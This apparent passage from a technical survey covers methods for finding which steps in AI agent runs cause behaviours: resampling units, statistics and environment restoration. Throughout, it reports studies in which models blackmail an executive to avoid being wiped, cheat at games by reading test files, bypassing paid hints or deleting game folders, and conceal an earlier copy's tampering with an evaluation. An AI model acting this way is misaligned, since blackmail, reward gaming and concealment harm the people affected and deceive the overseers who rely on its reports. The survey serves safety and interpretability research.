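A score near zero can therefore mean that a step did nothing or that something else took its place. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a rough bound for text reasoning: if a model follows k separate lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of them. The paper infers about three lines for a model whose steps were necessary 37 percent of the time. This inference is loose, because if every line is sufficient, breaking one should leave the answer unchanged.

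A step can also be redundant because earlier steps have already settled the answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai and Yan (2026) truncated correct solutions to mathematics problems and forced the model to answer. Depending on the model and the problem set, they could remove the last 61 to 93 percent of the steps without losing the correct answer.

Macar and colleagues keep a removed idea out of the rest of the reasoning by resampling repeatedly. They resample the text from a chosen sentence onwards and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the matching sentence. The original sentence's *resilience* is the number of times they resample before the idea no longer reappears.

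An adjusted score, *counterfactual++ importance*, compares outcomes when the sentence is present with outcomes when neither the sentence nor anything similar appears in the rest of the reasoning. The ordinary score requires only that the replacement at that one position have a different meaning.

For the agent that reads the grading script, the equivalent would be to resample every action that opens the script at step 5 or later. Discarding the continuations in which the agent opens it would be less reliable, because the remaining ones might be those in which the agent found an honest solution early. Their low cheating rate would then have little to do with the script.

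### The blackmail experiments

Macar and colleagues applied both scores to their blackmail scenario, which they adapted from earlier research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the inbox that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 pm, seven minutes after the session starts, and that Kyle is having an affair. For each of the four models, the researchers collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail. They sorted the sentences into six kinds, including assessing the situation, spotting leverage, making a plan and stating a wish to survive.

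The ordinary score was about the same for every kind of sentence. Only the adjusted score distinguished plans from statements about survival, for which it was about 0.001 to 0.003 (KL divergence). Statements about survival were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four redraws.

The high score for plans comes partly from the method itself. A typical plan sentence proposes emailing Kyle and threatening to expose his affair. If the researchers exclude every sentence like it from the rest of the reasoning, blackmail becomes unlikely almost by definition. This doesn't explain the low score for statements about survival, so that result is more informative.

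But the low score applies only to the written statements. The messages about the wipe stay in the prompt no matter which sentences the researchers remove, so they could still influence the model through a motive to survive that it never writes down. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim it settles whether current models try to preserve themselves.

The tendency to return to an earlier course may also explain why handwritten edits had so little effect on blackmail. The researchers inserted handwritten sentences, on-policy sentences, sentences from other models and sentences from the same model in a different context, all at the five most influential positions in each text.

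Immediately after the insertion, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in 64.7 percent of cases and on-policy sentences in 67.4 percent. These rates are close, but the two kinds had very different effects on the final outcome, so the model probably often responded to a handwritten sentence and later went back to blackmail. Sentences that the same model had written in another context did no better than handwritten ones, so any inserted sentence probably has to fit its context to be effective.

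On mathematics problems, by contrast, 32.3 percent of on-policy insertions had no visible effect on the surrounding text, compared with 9.2 percent of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The evidence for preferring on-policy edits is therefore strongest for open-ended decisions, which are probably closer to what most agents do.

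### Influence spread over the whole run

There may be no step with a large importance, even when every step's importance has been measured accurately. Macar and colleagues found this pattern when they studied how a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer.

Researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, with and without a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept 40 problems on which this hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each problem, they picked one reasoning text in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first sentence of that text into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

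The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, and Macar and colleagues summarise the result in their slides as "no single pivot point". The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. These models often begin to correct themselves with the word "Wait", which appeared 30 percent less often when the hint was present.

The evidence for diffuse influence is that the rate climbed without a jump. The climb itself is expected, because nearly any reasoning text that ends in an answer will bring that answer's rate close to 1 by its last sentence. The blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* transplanted the 14B model's reasoning into two smaller models and included correct reasoning as a control. The correct reasoning raised the rate of the correct answer by 0.57 and 0.48, about as much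 as hinted reasoning raised the rate of the hinted answer (0.63 and 0.47).

For the original 14B model on 28 of the problems, the same post reports a rate of 0.30 with no transplanted reasoning and 0.99 with all of it. If the reasoning has 35 sentences that contribute equally, each adds about 0.02. Distinguishing an effect of that size from zero could require as many as 5,000 continuations per bank.

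If 40 steps of a run contribute equally, any five account for one eighth of the total, so no selector can do better than random choice. A selector that always returns five steps will still return five, and its output won't show that they are no more important than the rest. So when a selector fails to beat random choice in an experiment, the cause may lie more in the runs than in the selector.

A few evenly spaced banks can reveal the problem. Because importances add up, the outcome rate after step 20 minus the rate after step 10 is the combined importance of the ten steps in between. If the rate changes by a similar amount in every stretch, ranking individual steps is probably of little use. If it changes much more in one stretch, the researcher can look more closely there, although opposite effects within a stretch can cancel out.

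Combining many runs makes small effects easier to measure. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They made versions of eight résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and generated 500 reasoning texts for each version. They then drew a single continuation from every sentence, grouped sentences with similar meanings, and averaged each group's effect on the rate of "yes" answers.

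Most of the effects were only a few percentage points. For one résumé, a sentence reminding the model that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate by 7.5 points. For another, a remark that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. Even for a kind of sentence that appears once in each of 2,000 texts, the standard error can be about 1.6 points, so many of the one- or two-point effects could be noise.

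The groups also helped explain a bias. The sentences that appeared more often for Black female names than for white male names tended to favour a yes, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect, though this was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Pooling of this kind explains what tends to sway a model across many runs, but it doesn't identify the step that decided a particular run. It also needs steps that recur in similar form, which may be harder to find in long agent runs than in reviews of the same résumé.

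Influence that looks diffuse in small units may be concentrated in larger ones. If thirty sentences add 0.02 each and all belong to the reasoning before one tool call, they make up a single agent step with an importance of 0.60. The transplant experiment concerned sentences within one answer, so it doesn't show that influence in agent runs is spread thinly over actions. But larger units can seem decisive simply because they contain more. If a researcher treats the whole run as one step, its importance is the entire difference between the outcome and the base rate, which doesn't show which part of the run mattered.

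### How many runs lack a single trigger

It is hard to say how often agent behaviour has no single trigger, because most labels are made on the assumption that there is one. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,351 agent runs and labelled exactly one primary cause in each. They chose a single cause because unordered sets of causes would be more ambiguous and annotators would label them less consistently. For unsafe actions, they also labelled any further contributing steps they found. An *attack chain* contains the steps through which an attacker's influence spreads, and an *execution chain* contains the steps through which the agent carries out the unsafe act.

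Chen and colleagues conclude that many unsafe behaviours "cannot be adequately explained by a single triggering component alone". Their labels support a weaker claim. Of the 532 runs with unsafe actions, 215 (about 40 percent) have an execution chain, but an execution chain may contain only the steps that carry out a decision already made, like issuing the refund in Shah's customer-support example. Attack chains are closer to joint causes, as when a user builds up a pretext over several messages before asking for a password. They appear in 127 runs (about 24 percent) and average only about 1.4 steps besides the primary cause. Most unsafe runs therefore have one labelled trigger, sometimes with one or two contributing steps, and few resemble the slow accumulation in the transplant experiment.

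These figures are based on explanations of the runs by annotators, which were mostly language models, with some human review. Chen and colleagues didn't rerun the agents to test the labels, and they acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations. Annotators had to name a primary cause for every run, so we can't tell from the labels how many runs had none.

One of their baseline tests does suggest that single-step measures miss attack chains in particular. They deleted one component of the record at a time and measured how much each deletion lowered the model's probability of the unsafe action. The three components with the largest effects included 64 to 90 percent of the labelled execution-chain steps, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21 to 29 percent of the attack-chain steps. Substitution may be one reason, since deleting one of several messages that build the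 same pretext leaves the others in place.

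## Tokens, sentences or actions: choosing the unit to resample

A researcher can find a decision only at the points where continuations start. An agent usually reasons before it acts, so the researcher can start continuations at each action, each sentence of the reasoning, or each token. This choice affects both the explanation the researcher reaches and how much sampling is needed.

Suppose at step 2 of the four-step run, the agent writes three sentences before it opens the test file, and the researcher knows the cheating rate after each sentence. The rate before the step is 0.20.

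| Part of step 2 | Cheating rate after it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| "The bug could be anywhere in the project." | 0.20 | 0 |
| "The quickest way to a pass is to see what the test checks." | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| "I'll open the test file." | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| The command and its result | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The parts sum to 0.60, the importance of the whole step, because importances add up whatever the size of the units. Someone who resamples whole actions will conclude that opening the test file led to the cheating, and might hide the file. If they resample sentences instead, they will conclude that the agent was looking for the quickest way to pass, and might change the instructions. If the second explanation is right, an agent that can't open the test file may well find another shortcut.

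Resampling tokens instead of actions doesn't raise the bound on the average number of influential steps, but it leaves many more places to search for them. The reasoning texts in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Drawing 100 continuations from every sentence takes about 14,000 per text, and drawing 100 from every token would take about 420,000.

### Single tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested whether a single token can decide an answer. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question by always choosing the most probable token. At each position in the response, they sampled 30 continuations from every token to which GPT-3.5 gave a probability of at least 5 percent. A second model extracted the final answers, which the researchers weighted by GPT-3.5's probabilities to get a distribution of answers at each position.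 They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in that distribution. Analyzing one response took about a million tokens, which cost about $2, so they studied only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

The share of responses with at least one sudden change ranged from 0 percent on a coin-flip puzzle to 63 percent on a task of joining the last letters of names. In one response, GPT-3.5 was trying to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common in the continuations until the model wrote "Mia" at position 34. After that, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967.

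Other forks are harder to interpret. In a word problem about energy use, the leading answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". A token like this can have a large measured effect but tell us almost nothing about why the model reached its answer.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) drew far more continuations from two models with 8 billion parameters. It sampled 200 per candidate token or sentence on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 on two of those questions. With 1,000 continuations, the distribution of answers changed smoothly almost everywhere, with sharp jumps at a few forks. With 20, it was difficult to tell real jumps from sampling noise by eye.

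They also tried sampling at wider intervals. Close to a fork, with 30 continuations per candidate, the average error in the answer distribution was about 0.07 when they sampled every fourth token, 0.09 for every eighth and 0.16 for every sixteenth. The error hardly grew at intervals wider than sixteen tokens, because by then they had in effect missed the fork. A coarse unit has the same drawback when a decision takes only a few words.

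Pooling the answers from neighbouring positions between forks can reduce the noise. With samples at every fourth token, pooling made 30 continuations about as accurate as 100, although it gave slightly worse estimates at the largest forks. It will probably help less with whole actions, because a run of 20 actions has few neighbouring positions to pool.

### Sentences

Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence as a compromise, because a single token rarely expresses a complete thought and a paragraph may combine several. They studied ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. This is a sensible choice, because there is most to explain when the outcome could go either way. In each solution, they considered only the sentences before the point where more than 98 percent of continuations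 agreed on an answer.

A language model sorted the sentences into eight types, such as recalling a fact, calculating, planning, and expressing doubt or backtracking. The planning and backtracking sentences that ranked highest in resampling also ranked high in a separate analysis of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text as it writes. Some attention components focused on a few earlier sentences, which were often plans, expressions of doubt or checks of earlier work.

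The two methods' results match much less closely for individual sentences. The correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences was 0.22. The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time, and the effects on later sentences correlated at 0.20 with those from resampling. So there is fairly good evidence that plans matter more than calculations in this kind of text, but a high score for a single sentence needs more support. It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to agents, because an agent may have to abandon its plan after an error message.

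Macar and colleagues used the same unit for their blackmail texts. Both groups could stop their models' reasoning after any sentence and have the model continue from there. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are available only through an online service (an API) that returns a summary of the reasoning and doesn't let researchers resample from the middle of it. For models like these, the smallest unit a researcher can resample is the action.

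### o3 and the paid hint

Gerson and Aditya adapted the sentence method to whole actions in their study of cheating at board games. An action here is a step and any reasoning before it.

Each model had a command line and a program that ran tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board, with four in a row to win. A win added 10 points, and a draw or a loss subtracted 1. The model first lost a practice game to a perfect opponent, which showed how strong the opponent was. In the official game, the model could give up points for a hint that gave the best next move. It could also cheat, for example by running the hint software directly to get the hint without losing points.

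The hint also made resampling more informative. Without it, each model cheated in nearly all of its runs or in almost none, so there was little variation between runs for individual actions to explain. With the hint available, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro bought it less and cheated more as it required more points. They almost never bought it when it required 11 points, which was more than a win was worth. Three weaker models often bought it even then, so Gerson and Aditya didn't study them further.

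The outcome measure is the *hint-hack ratio*, the number of runs in which the model took a hint divided by the number in which it took a hint or cheated. If the model did both in a run, only the first counts. Runs with neither are left out. A lower ratio means more cheating relative to hints.

Before resampling anything, Gerson and Aditya looked for a pattern across many ordinary runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled every action, and they plotted the labels as heatmaps, with one row per run and separate plots for runs that ended in cheating, a hint or neither. In the runs that ended in cheating, o3 had often tried to read the source code of the opponent or the hint software. The researchers had compiled that code, so the attempt produced only an error. This correlation gave them a hypothesis to test.

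They then picked two cheating runs and two hint runs at random and resampled every action with banks of 20. In both cheating runs, the action with the most influence towards cheating was the failed attempt to read the code, at action 3 in one run and action 7 in the other. In one hint run, the most influential action was starting the practice game without trying to read the code. In the other, the influence was spread over actions 5 to 7, where o3 also moved straight to the practice game and the ratio rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8.

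All four runs therefore branch at the choice between inspecting the code and starting to play. The earlier actions were almost identical in every run, so Gerson and Aditya argue that none of them could explain why the outcomes differed.

They can't say why a failed command should lead to cheating, but they raise the possibility that the reasoning before the command is the cause. In one cheating run, the summary of that reasoning includes a wish to maximise the score by avoiding hints. A model thinking this way might both look for weaknesses in the opponent's code and cheat later, even if the failed command had no effect.

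Resampling whole actions can't separate these explanations, because redrawing the action also redraws the reasoning before it. A researcher could insert the failed command into the record without the reasoning and see whether cheating still rises. But the edited record would be off-policy, so a null result would be hard to interpret.

### GPT-5

Gerson and Aditya applied the same procedure to GPT-5 and found no comparable pattern. GPT-5's attempts to read the source code were not associated with cheating, and labelling its actions in other ways, such as by how hopeless its position seemed, didn't separate the outcomes either. Gerson and Aditya still resampled three runs, one that ended in a hint and two that ended in cheating.

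In the hint run, the ratio drifted towards 1. The three most influential actions were reading the game program, starting the practice game and playing a move in it. Gerson and Aditya see no obvious reason why these should matter, and suggest that reasoning in favour of the hint may have built up gradually.

The changes in the two cheating runs were abrupt. In one, the decisive action was GPT-5 importing the hint software itself to avoid paying for hints. It did not do this in any of 20 redraws of that action. In the other, GPT-5 played the official game honestly until it was losing, then deleted the game's folder to try to start again. Deleting the folder was also a rare choice at that point.

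Gerson and Aditya warn that, in a single run, it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a general cause or a rare draw. A high score for a rare draw still correctly identifies where that run departed from the model's usual behaviour, and the explanation may be that the model happened to take an unlikely action. But a rare draw can't explain why GPT-5 cheats as often as it does. In a separate test from one fixed point after a lost practice game, GPT-5 cheated in 43 of 200 continuations, and a rare action in one of those 43 would explain little about the other 42.

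They think resampling GPT-5's sentences would plausibly have revealed more structure. They also say they can't tell how much of the negative result comes from the limits of working through an API and how much from having only two weeks. The whole project, including the price tests and heatmaps as well as the resampling, cost about $3,000, nearly all of it for API calls. Excluding experiments that they discarded or that contained bugs, it cost about $2,500.

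### How much 20 continuations can show

The standard error of an outcome rate p from n continuations is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. For the difference between two banks of 20, it can therefore reach

√(0.25/20 + 0.25/20) ≈ 0.16.

The hint-hack ratio is less precise than this whenever some continuations neither cheat nor take a hint. If only ten continuations in each bank count, the standard error can reach 0.22, and with five it can reach 0.32. In GPT-5's second cheating run, none of the 20 continuations at action 12 cheated or took a hint, and at action 13 one cheated and one took a hint. Gerson and Aditya themselves call the metric misleading there.

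Leaving out these runs can also make an action appear to cause cheating when it doesn't. Suppose that before an action, 8 of 20 continuations take a hint and 2 cheat, and that after it, 2 of 20 take a hint and 2 cheat. The ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.50 although the cheating rate hasn't changed. Reporting the rates of cheating, hints and neither separately would be safer. Each rate is an average over all runs, so the results on adding importances and on the number of large importances both apply to it. The second result doesn't apply to the ratio, because the runs included in the ratio change from one action to the next.

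Picking the largest of several noisy scores also introduces error. In a run of ten actions that have no influence, with an outcome rate of one half, the largest apparent effect in one direction would average about 0.25. The rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in o3's hint run would be weak evidence on its own, since it covers three actions and is about two standard errors even if every continuation counted.

GPT-5's hint run contains a larger jump, from about 0.5 to about 0.9, at the action that starts the practice game. The case for o3 depends on consistency rather than the size of the effect, since the heatmaps had pointed to one choice before the resampling and that choice then ranked first in all four runs. If each run had ten actions and noise alone decided the ranking, this would happen only about three times in 10,000, allowing for the run where the peak covers three actions. Chance is therefore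 an unlikely explanation for the pattern in o3, though the finding covers only one model in one game. GPT-5's jump has no such support from other runs, even though starting to play also pushed o3 towards the hint.

### Decisions inside the reasoning

The API summaries allow a rough substitute for sentence resampling. Gerson and Aditya sorted the 200 GPT-5 continuations by whether the first summary expressed ethical concern about cheating. Those with concerns had a hint-hack ratio about 11 points lower, which means more cheating. But concern about using an exploit can arise only after the model has considered one. Among the continuations that considered an exploit, the ratio was about 3 points higher for those with concerns. Neither difference was statistically significant. Sorting continuations this way shows only which thoughts occur together with cheating, whereas resampling a sentence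 can test whether it has an effect.

In their follow-up, *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson turned to models with public weights, which they could interrupt in the middle of their reasoning. In one test, the model has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in 15 guesses, with feedback that is wrong 30 percent of the time. The guessing program's source code shows which file contains the number. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated by reading that file in 76.8 percent of runs.

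The model's reasoning before its first action often exceeds 300 paragraphs, and when it considers cheating there, it usually does so close to the end. Aditya and Gerson measured, after each paragraph, the probability that the model's next words would be "But maybe we can cheat". By this measure, the runs fell into two groups within the first ten paragraphs. About 80 percent of the runs in one group went on to cheat, and very few in the other did. Without this measurement, a reader would probably conclude that the model tried honest methods, ran out of ideas and then decided to cheat.

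Resampling supported this. The model cheated in 96 of 147 continuations from one opening paragraph and 63 of 167 from another, a difference of about five standard errors. A related model, Kimi K2.5, cheated in only 6 of 99 ordinary runs, but in 25 of 29 that began with the first paragraph of one of those cheating runs. The paragraphs that led to cheating tended to discuss the test, such as its rules and how the answer would be graded, while the others went straight to the problem.

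Resampling by action would correctly assign high importance to the first action in these runs, because the action includes the reasoning before it. But the researcher would see only an ordinary first command and couldn't tell which paragraph of the reasoning mattered. Something similar may have happened with o3.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also finds that decisions form before the action. It tracks which move agents in simple grid worlds prefer as they reason. The preference sharpens around one point in the reasoning, which the paper calls a commitment point, a term Shah uses differently. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision and then forced the agent to choose, the choice followed the transplanted reasoning.

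Sentence resampling can also be imprecise. In another test, Aditya and Gerson studied why DeepSeek R1 conceals that an earlier copy of itself had tampered with an evaluation. They drew 50 continuations from before and after each sentence in two runs. In the run where R1 lied, the highest score was 0.207, for a sentence noting that the earlier copy had already done the tampering. If none of the sentences in a 50-sentence text had any influence, the highest score from noise alone would still average about 0.22, so this result is weak evidence that the sentence mattered.

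They have stronger evidence from many runs. Repeatedly resampling to keep out all sentences about the earlier copy lowered the rate of deception from 46.9 to 33.0 percent. Changing the prompt so that an employee had done the tampering lowered it to 7.4 percent. Across all their tests, Aditya and Gerson found that changing the prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to check an explanation. They also briefly tried resampling the reasoning in a test where a model exposed its company's wrongdoing in an email, but got no promising results.

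Changes to the prompt can mislead too. In the tic-tac-toe study, losing the practice game made o3 cheat more and buy more hints, but telling it in the prompt that it had lost had little effect. Gerson and Aditya therefore recommend letting a model go through an experience rather than describing it to the model. Resampling from an actual prefix does this by default.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that much earlier work on interpreting models concerns a single pass through the network or a single reasoning text, and that it isn't yet clear which methods suit long agent runs. *Model Incrimination* offers six agent environments for practising investigating agent runs.

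The right unit also depends on the purpose. Someone repairing a run needs a point where the agent could act differently, and it matters little which sentence led to the original action, so whole actions are a natural choice. *ToolAnchor* (2026), which trains agents to use tools better, works with rounds of tool use. In one of its examples, an agent searching for the source of an image dismisses useful results as generic, switches to a text search and answers wrongly. A second model picks out that round and writes a version in which the agent follows up on the results.

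To explain a run, a researcher who can interrupt the reasoning can start by resampling actions, then resample sentences where it seems worthwhile. Consider a run of 40 actions, each with 50 sentences of reasoning. Drawing 100 continuations from every sentence requires 200,000 continuations. Drawing 20 from each action and then 100 from each sentence of the most influential action requires only 5,800. However, large effects within one action may cancel out, in which case the researcher would never resample its sentences.

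## Restoring the agent and its environment at a step

Resampling measures a step's influence only if every continuation starts from the situation the agent faced in the original run. When a model solves a math problem, that situation is the text so far. An agent also changes files, databases and sometimes other people's systems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing turns from the prompt does not undo a file write or a request to an outside service.

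### What has to match

To restore the agent, the researcher needs the same model and settings, instructions, tool descriptions, and record of messages and results. If the original agent could still read its earlier reasoning, the restored agent needs it too. The software also has to format the record in the same way, and formatting errors are easy to miss. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, reran agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Checksums confirmed that the files were identical, but for one model the template that turns a conversation into model input was wrong. When Zhang repeated the reruns for that model, one measured rate changed by 12.3 percentage points.

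*Belayer* (2026), a system that recovers agent training from crashes, divides the environment into files, running programs and external systems. Suppose a coding agent starts a web server at step 5 and tests it at step 9. If a researcher resumes the run from just before step 9 but restores only the files, the server won't be running, and the agent will get a connection error that didn't occur in the original run.

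"The current time" also means something different after a restore, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out. A support agent that could approve a refund on the last day of the return period can't approve it if a researcher resumes the run a week later.

All these parts have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible mismatches. If a researcher restores the files but leaves a program running, the program's memory still holds file contents that no longer exist. If the researcher restores only the program, it works on files that have changed since its state was saved.

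The model's server can also carry state over from an earlier branch, because it saves computation by keeping intermediate results for text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of open-weight models in which state left over from an abandoned branch changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

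### Forkable environments

Let s be the environment's state at the branch point, σ the operation that saves a state and ρ the operation that restores it. Li and colleagues call the environment *forkable at horizon h* if any fixed sequence of h actions has the same distribution of results whether it starts from ρ(σ(s)) or from s.

Fixing the actions removes the model's randomness, so the condition applies only to the environment. The environment can still include random tools, such as one that rolls a die, if the odds are the same after the restore. In a deterministic environment, the results have to be identical. The horizon needs to cover the rest of the run, because a restored environment may work correctly for three actions and fail at the fourth, when the agent contacts a program that is no longer running.

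The condition covers any sequence of actions, including ones the original agent never took. A researcher can usefully check that replaying the recorded actions returns the recorded results, but this tests only one sequence. The condition also applies to only one restored copy at a time. Twenty continuations that share a database could overwrite one another's records, so each continuation needs its own copy.

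Li and colleagues screened their coding tasks for random behaviour before training on them. They ran each task's known correct solution three times, changing the random seed and the test order each time, and kept the task only if the results agreed. This removed 6.8 percent of the candidates from one collection and 9.4 percent from another. Many of the discarded tests depended on details such as time zones or the order in which Python lists the members of a set.

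A test that fails at random 10 percent of the time gives the same result in all three runs about 73 percent of the time, so the screen will often miss it. The screen also checks only the tests, not the restore operation.

For tasks that contact the internet, Li and colleagues froze all software package versions and recorded the web responses that the correct solution received. If a branch makes a request that the correct solution never made, there is no recorded response to return. They excluded tasks where this happens, which is safe but biases the remaining collection towards tasks with predictable network use.

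### Four ways to re-run an agent

Researchers don't always need a complete restore. AgentLens, a tool from the AI security company Dreadnode, offers four methods, which the company's *Resampling & Replay* orders from least demanding to most thorough.

| Method | Tools run | Files reset | What a researcher can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw one response | No | No | How often the model picks each next action |
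| Edit the input and redraw | No | No | How the next action depends on the text |
| Rerun a session | Yes | To the start of the session | The outcome rate from the start |
| Resume mid-session | Yes | To the chosen turn | The outcome rate from that turn |

At step 2 of the four-step run, a researcher could redraw the response 20 times with far less compute than 20 continuations would take. If all 20 redraws open the test file, the model probably takes other actions less than 14 percent of the time (the 95 percent confidence limit). Importance is the contrast multiplied by that share, so the importance of step 2 would probably be below 0.14 too. If some redraws open the faulty code instead, the researcher still doesn't know whether those attempts would have ended in cheating, because redrawing a response doesn't run any tools.

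A researcher can edit the instructions, the model's earlier visible messages or the results of its tools. For example, the researcher could replace the test file's contents in a tool result with an error message and see whether the model still proposes to edit the test. Handwritten messages have the off-policy problem described earlier. After editing a tool result, the researcher also can't simply continue the run for many steps with real tools, because in this example the record would show an unreadable file while the file on disk was still readable.

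Rerunning a session from the start gives the base rate, but it can't isolate the effect of one step because every step differs between reruns. Only resuming mid-session produces the banks of continuations that the measures of influence require. AgentLens cuts the transcript at the chosen turn and gives each continuation its own copy of the working folder. It then resends the recorded results of the earlier tool calls and lets the model continue with real tools.

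Dreadnode calls this method experimental and warns that it likely has bugs. AgentLens takes a snapshot only at turns where it detects a file write. It restores the latest snapshot at or before the chosen turn, so an undetected write would be missing from the restored folder. AgentLens also can't undo changes outside that folder.

When resuming a run, a researcher can add a prompt but can't pick the next action. To compare actions, they can group the continuations by the first action the model takes. The comparison is fair because the model drew that action at random from an identical prefix. Grouping by a later event in the continuation would not be fair.

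### Saving files and memory

Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, is enough to restore the environment in many coding tasks. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps a separate Git repository outside the agent's folder and records the folder's contents after every model call and tool call. To restore an earlier point, it deletes files the agent has since created, reverses edits and brings back deleted files. It does not restore running programs.

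*SPROUT* (2026) works around this limitation by restricting the agent. Every tool call is a shell command that has to finish before the next one starts, and the agent can't leave processes running in the background. Everything that persists between turns is therefore on disk, so starting a fresh virtual machine with the saved disk fully restores the environment. The restriction has to be in place from the start of the run, so it can't help with a recorded run in which the agent left a server running.

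DeltaBox saves the contents of memory as well as files. It stores files in layers, and only the top layer accepts changes. To save a state, it freezes that layer and puts an empty one on top. To restore the state, it switches back to the earlier stack of layers. For memory, the running program makes a frozen copy of itself. A restore starts a new copy from the frozen one, and the two share memory until one of them changes it. This is fast because, on average, only 12.2 percent of program memory and about 0.005 percent of the file data change between steps.

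Dong and colleagues measured the average times on coding tasks where the agent searches a tree of possible solutions.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and repeat earlier actions | 0.31 s, once per run | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Copying files takes only 4 percent of the 14.2 seconds. The rest is spent restarting the agent and repeating its earlier actions. DeltaBox also saves while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so saving doesn't delay the agent. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen copy to free memory, it restores from disk in about 0.009 seconds.

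DeltaBox trades completeness for speed. It runs many branches inside one virtual machine, where they share all files outside the task's own folder, and it doesn't save those files. If an agent writes outside that folder, its changes could be visible to other branches. A whole-machine snapshot avoids this.

For explaining a single run, the slower snapshots are probably good enough. Twenty continuations from each of 40 steps need 800 restores, which take about 3.2 hours by repeating actions, 6 minutes with E2B and 1.5 seconds with DeltaBox. Running the model for 800 continuations usually takes much more than 6 minutes of computing time. In large-scale training, restoring can take a large share of the time. For each batch of 64 runs, Li and colleagues spent 36.2 seconds creating the branches and 28.1 seconds running them. *RippleCP* (2026) reports an average of 9.69 seconds to restore a coding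 agent without its process memory.

### What a restore can't bring back

Restoring a snapshot returns a system to an earlier state but cannot undo what it has already sent, such as an email. *ACRFence* (2026) identifies this as the output commit problem, long known in computing. An agent that resumes just before a payment may pay twice, and 20 continuations from that point could pay 20 times. Payment services often guard against accidental repeats, but in *ACRFence*'s tests, agents worded their requests differently after a restore, and the services did not detect the repeats. Each payment also changes the account that the next continuation sees, so the continuations no longer start from the same state.

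Researchers usually avoid side effects by using simulated, or mocked, tools, and Shah places real tools that have them out of scope. A mocked tool must return sensible results for actions the original agent never took. If it reports success no matter what the agent does, harmful and harmless branches will look the same.

Simulated people raise a similar difficulty. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) resumed agents from 129 restored states, each just after an agent had made an error in a task with tools and stored data. It kept a state only if replaying the run reproduced it exactly, and its software checked the state again before each continuation. In some tasks, a simulated customer responds live to the agent, which keeps the conversation coherent but adds the customer's randomness to the outcome. In others, the user's requests are scripted and may no longer fit once the agent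 changes course.

Hidden reasoning is harder to replace. According to Dreadnode, Anthropic's interface returns a model's reasoning with a cryptographic signature. A researcher can send the reasoning back unchanged, but the interface rejects it if it has been edited or lacks the signature. This allows faithful continuations but rules out experiments that alter the reasoning. When a provider returns only a summary, rebuilding the prefix from the visible text leaves out part of the agent's reasoning, unless the provider can reload the full reasoning itself.

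Variation at temperature 0 does no harm as long as both banks have the same kind of variation, because banks measure averages over random draws. It does prevent an exact repeat of a run on a hosted model, so Shah reports how often a replayed action matches the original. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did replay exactly. It is a bigger problem if a provider updates its model between the original run and the reruns, because the two then come from different models.

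### Re-executing the original action

Comparing alternative actions with the original run's single outcome makes them look better than they are if the researcher picked that run because it went badly. A second attempt will on average go better whatever the researcher changes. Suppose a researcher replaces step 2 of the four-step run with a different command that opens the same test file. The change makes no difference, and the agent cheats in 80 percent of continuations with either command. But the recorded run cheated, so it counts as a 100 percent cheating rate, and the change seems to lower cheating by 20 points.

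The remedy is to rerun the original action from the same restored state as many times as each alternative. In the example, both rates are then about 0.80, so the apparent benefit disappears. Zhang does this in ALFWorld, with 16 continuations for the original action and 16 for each of four alternatives, so the control takes one fifth of the computation. Canale and Soulis use the same kind of control for their repairs.

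Li and colleagues use the single recorded outcome instead of averaging reruns. That is acceptable in training, which pools thousands of runs, but not for explaining one run. If the true rate is 0.80, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with 0.09 for the average of 20 reruns.

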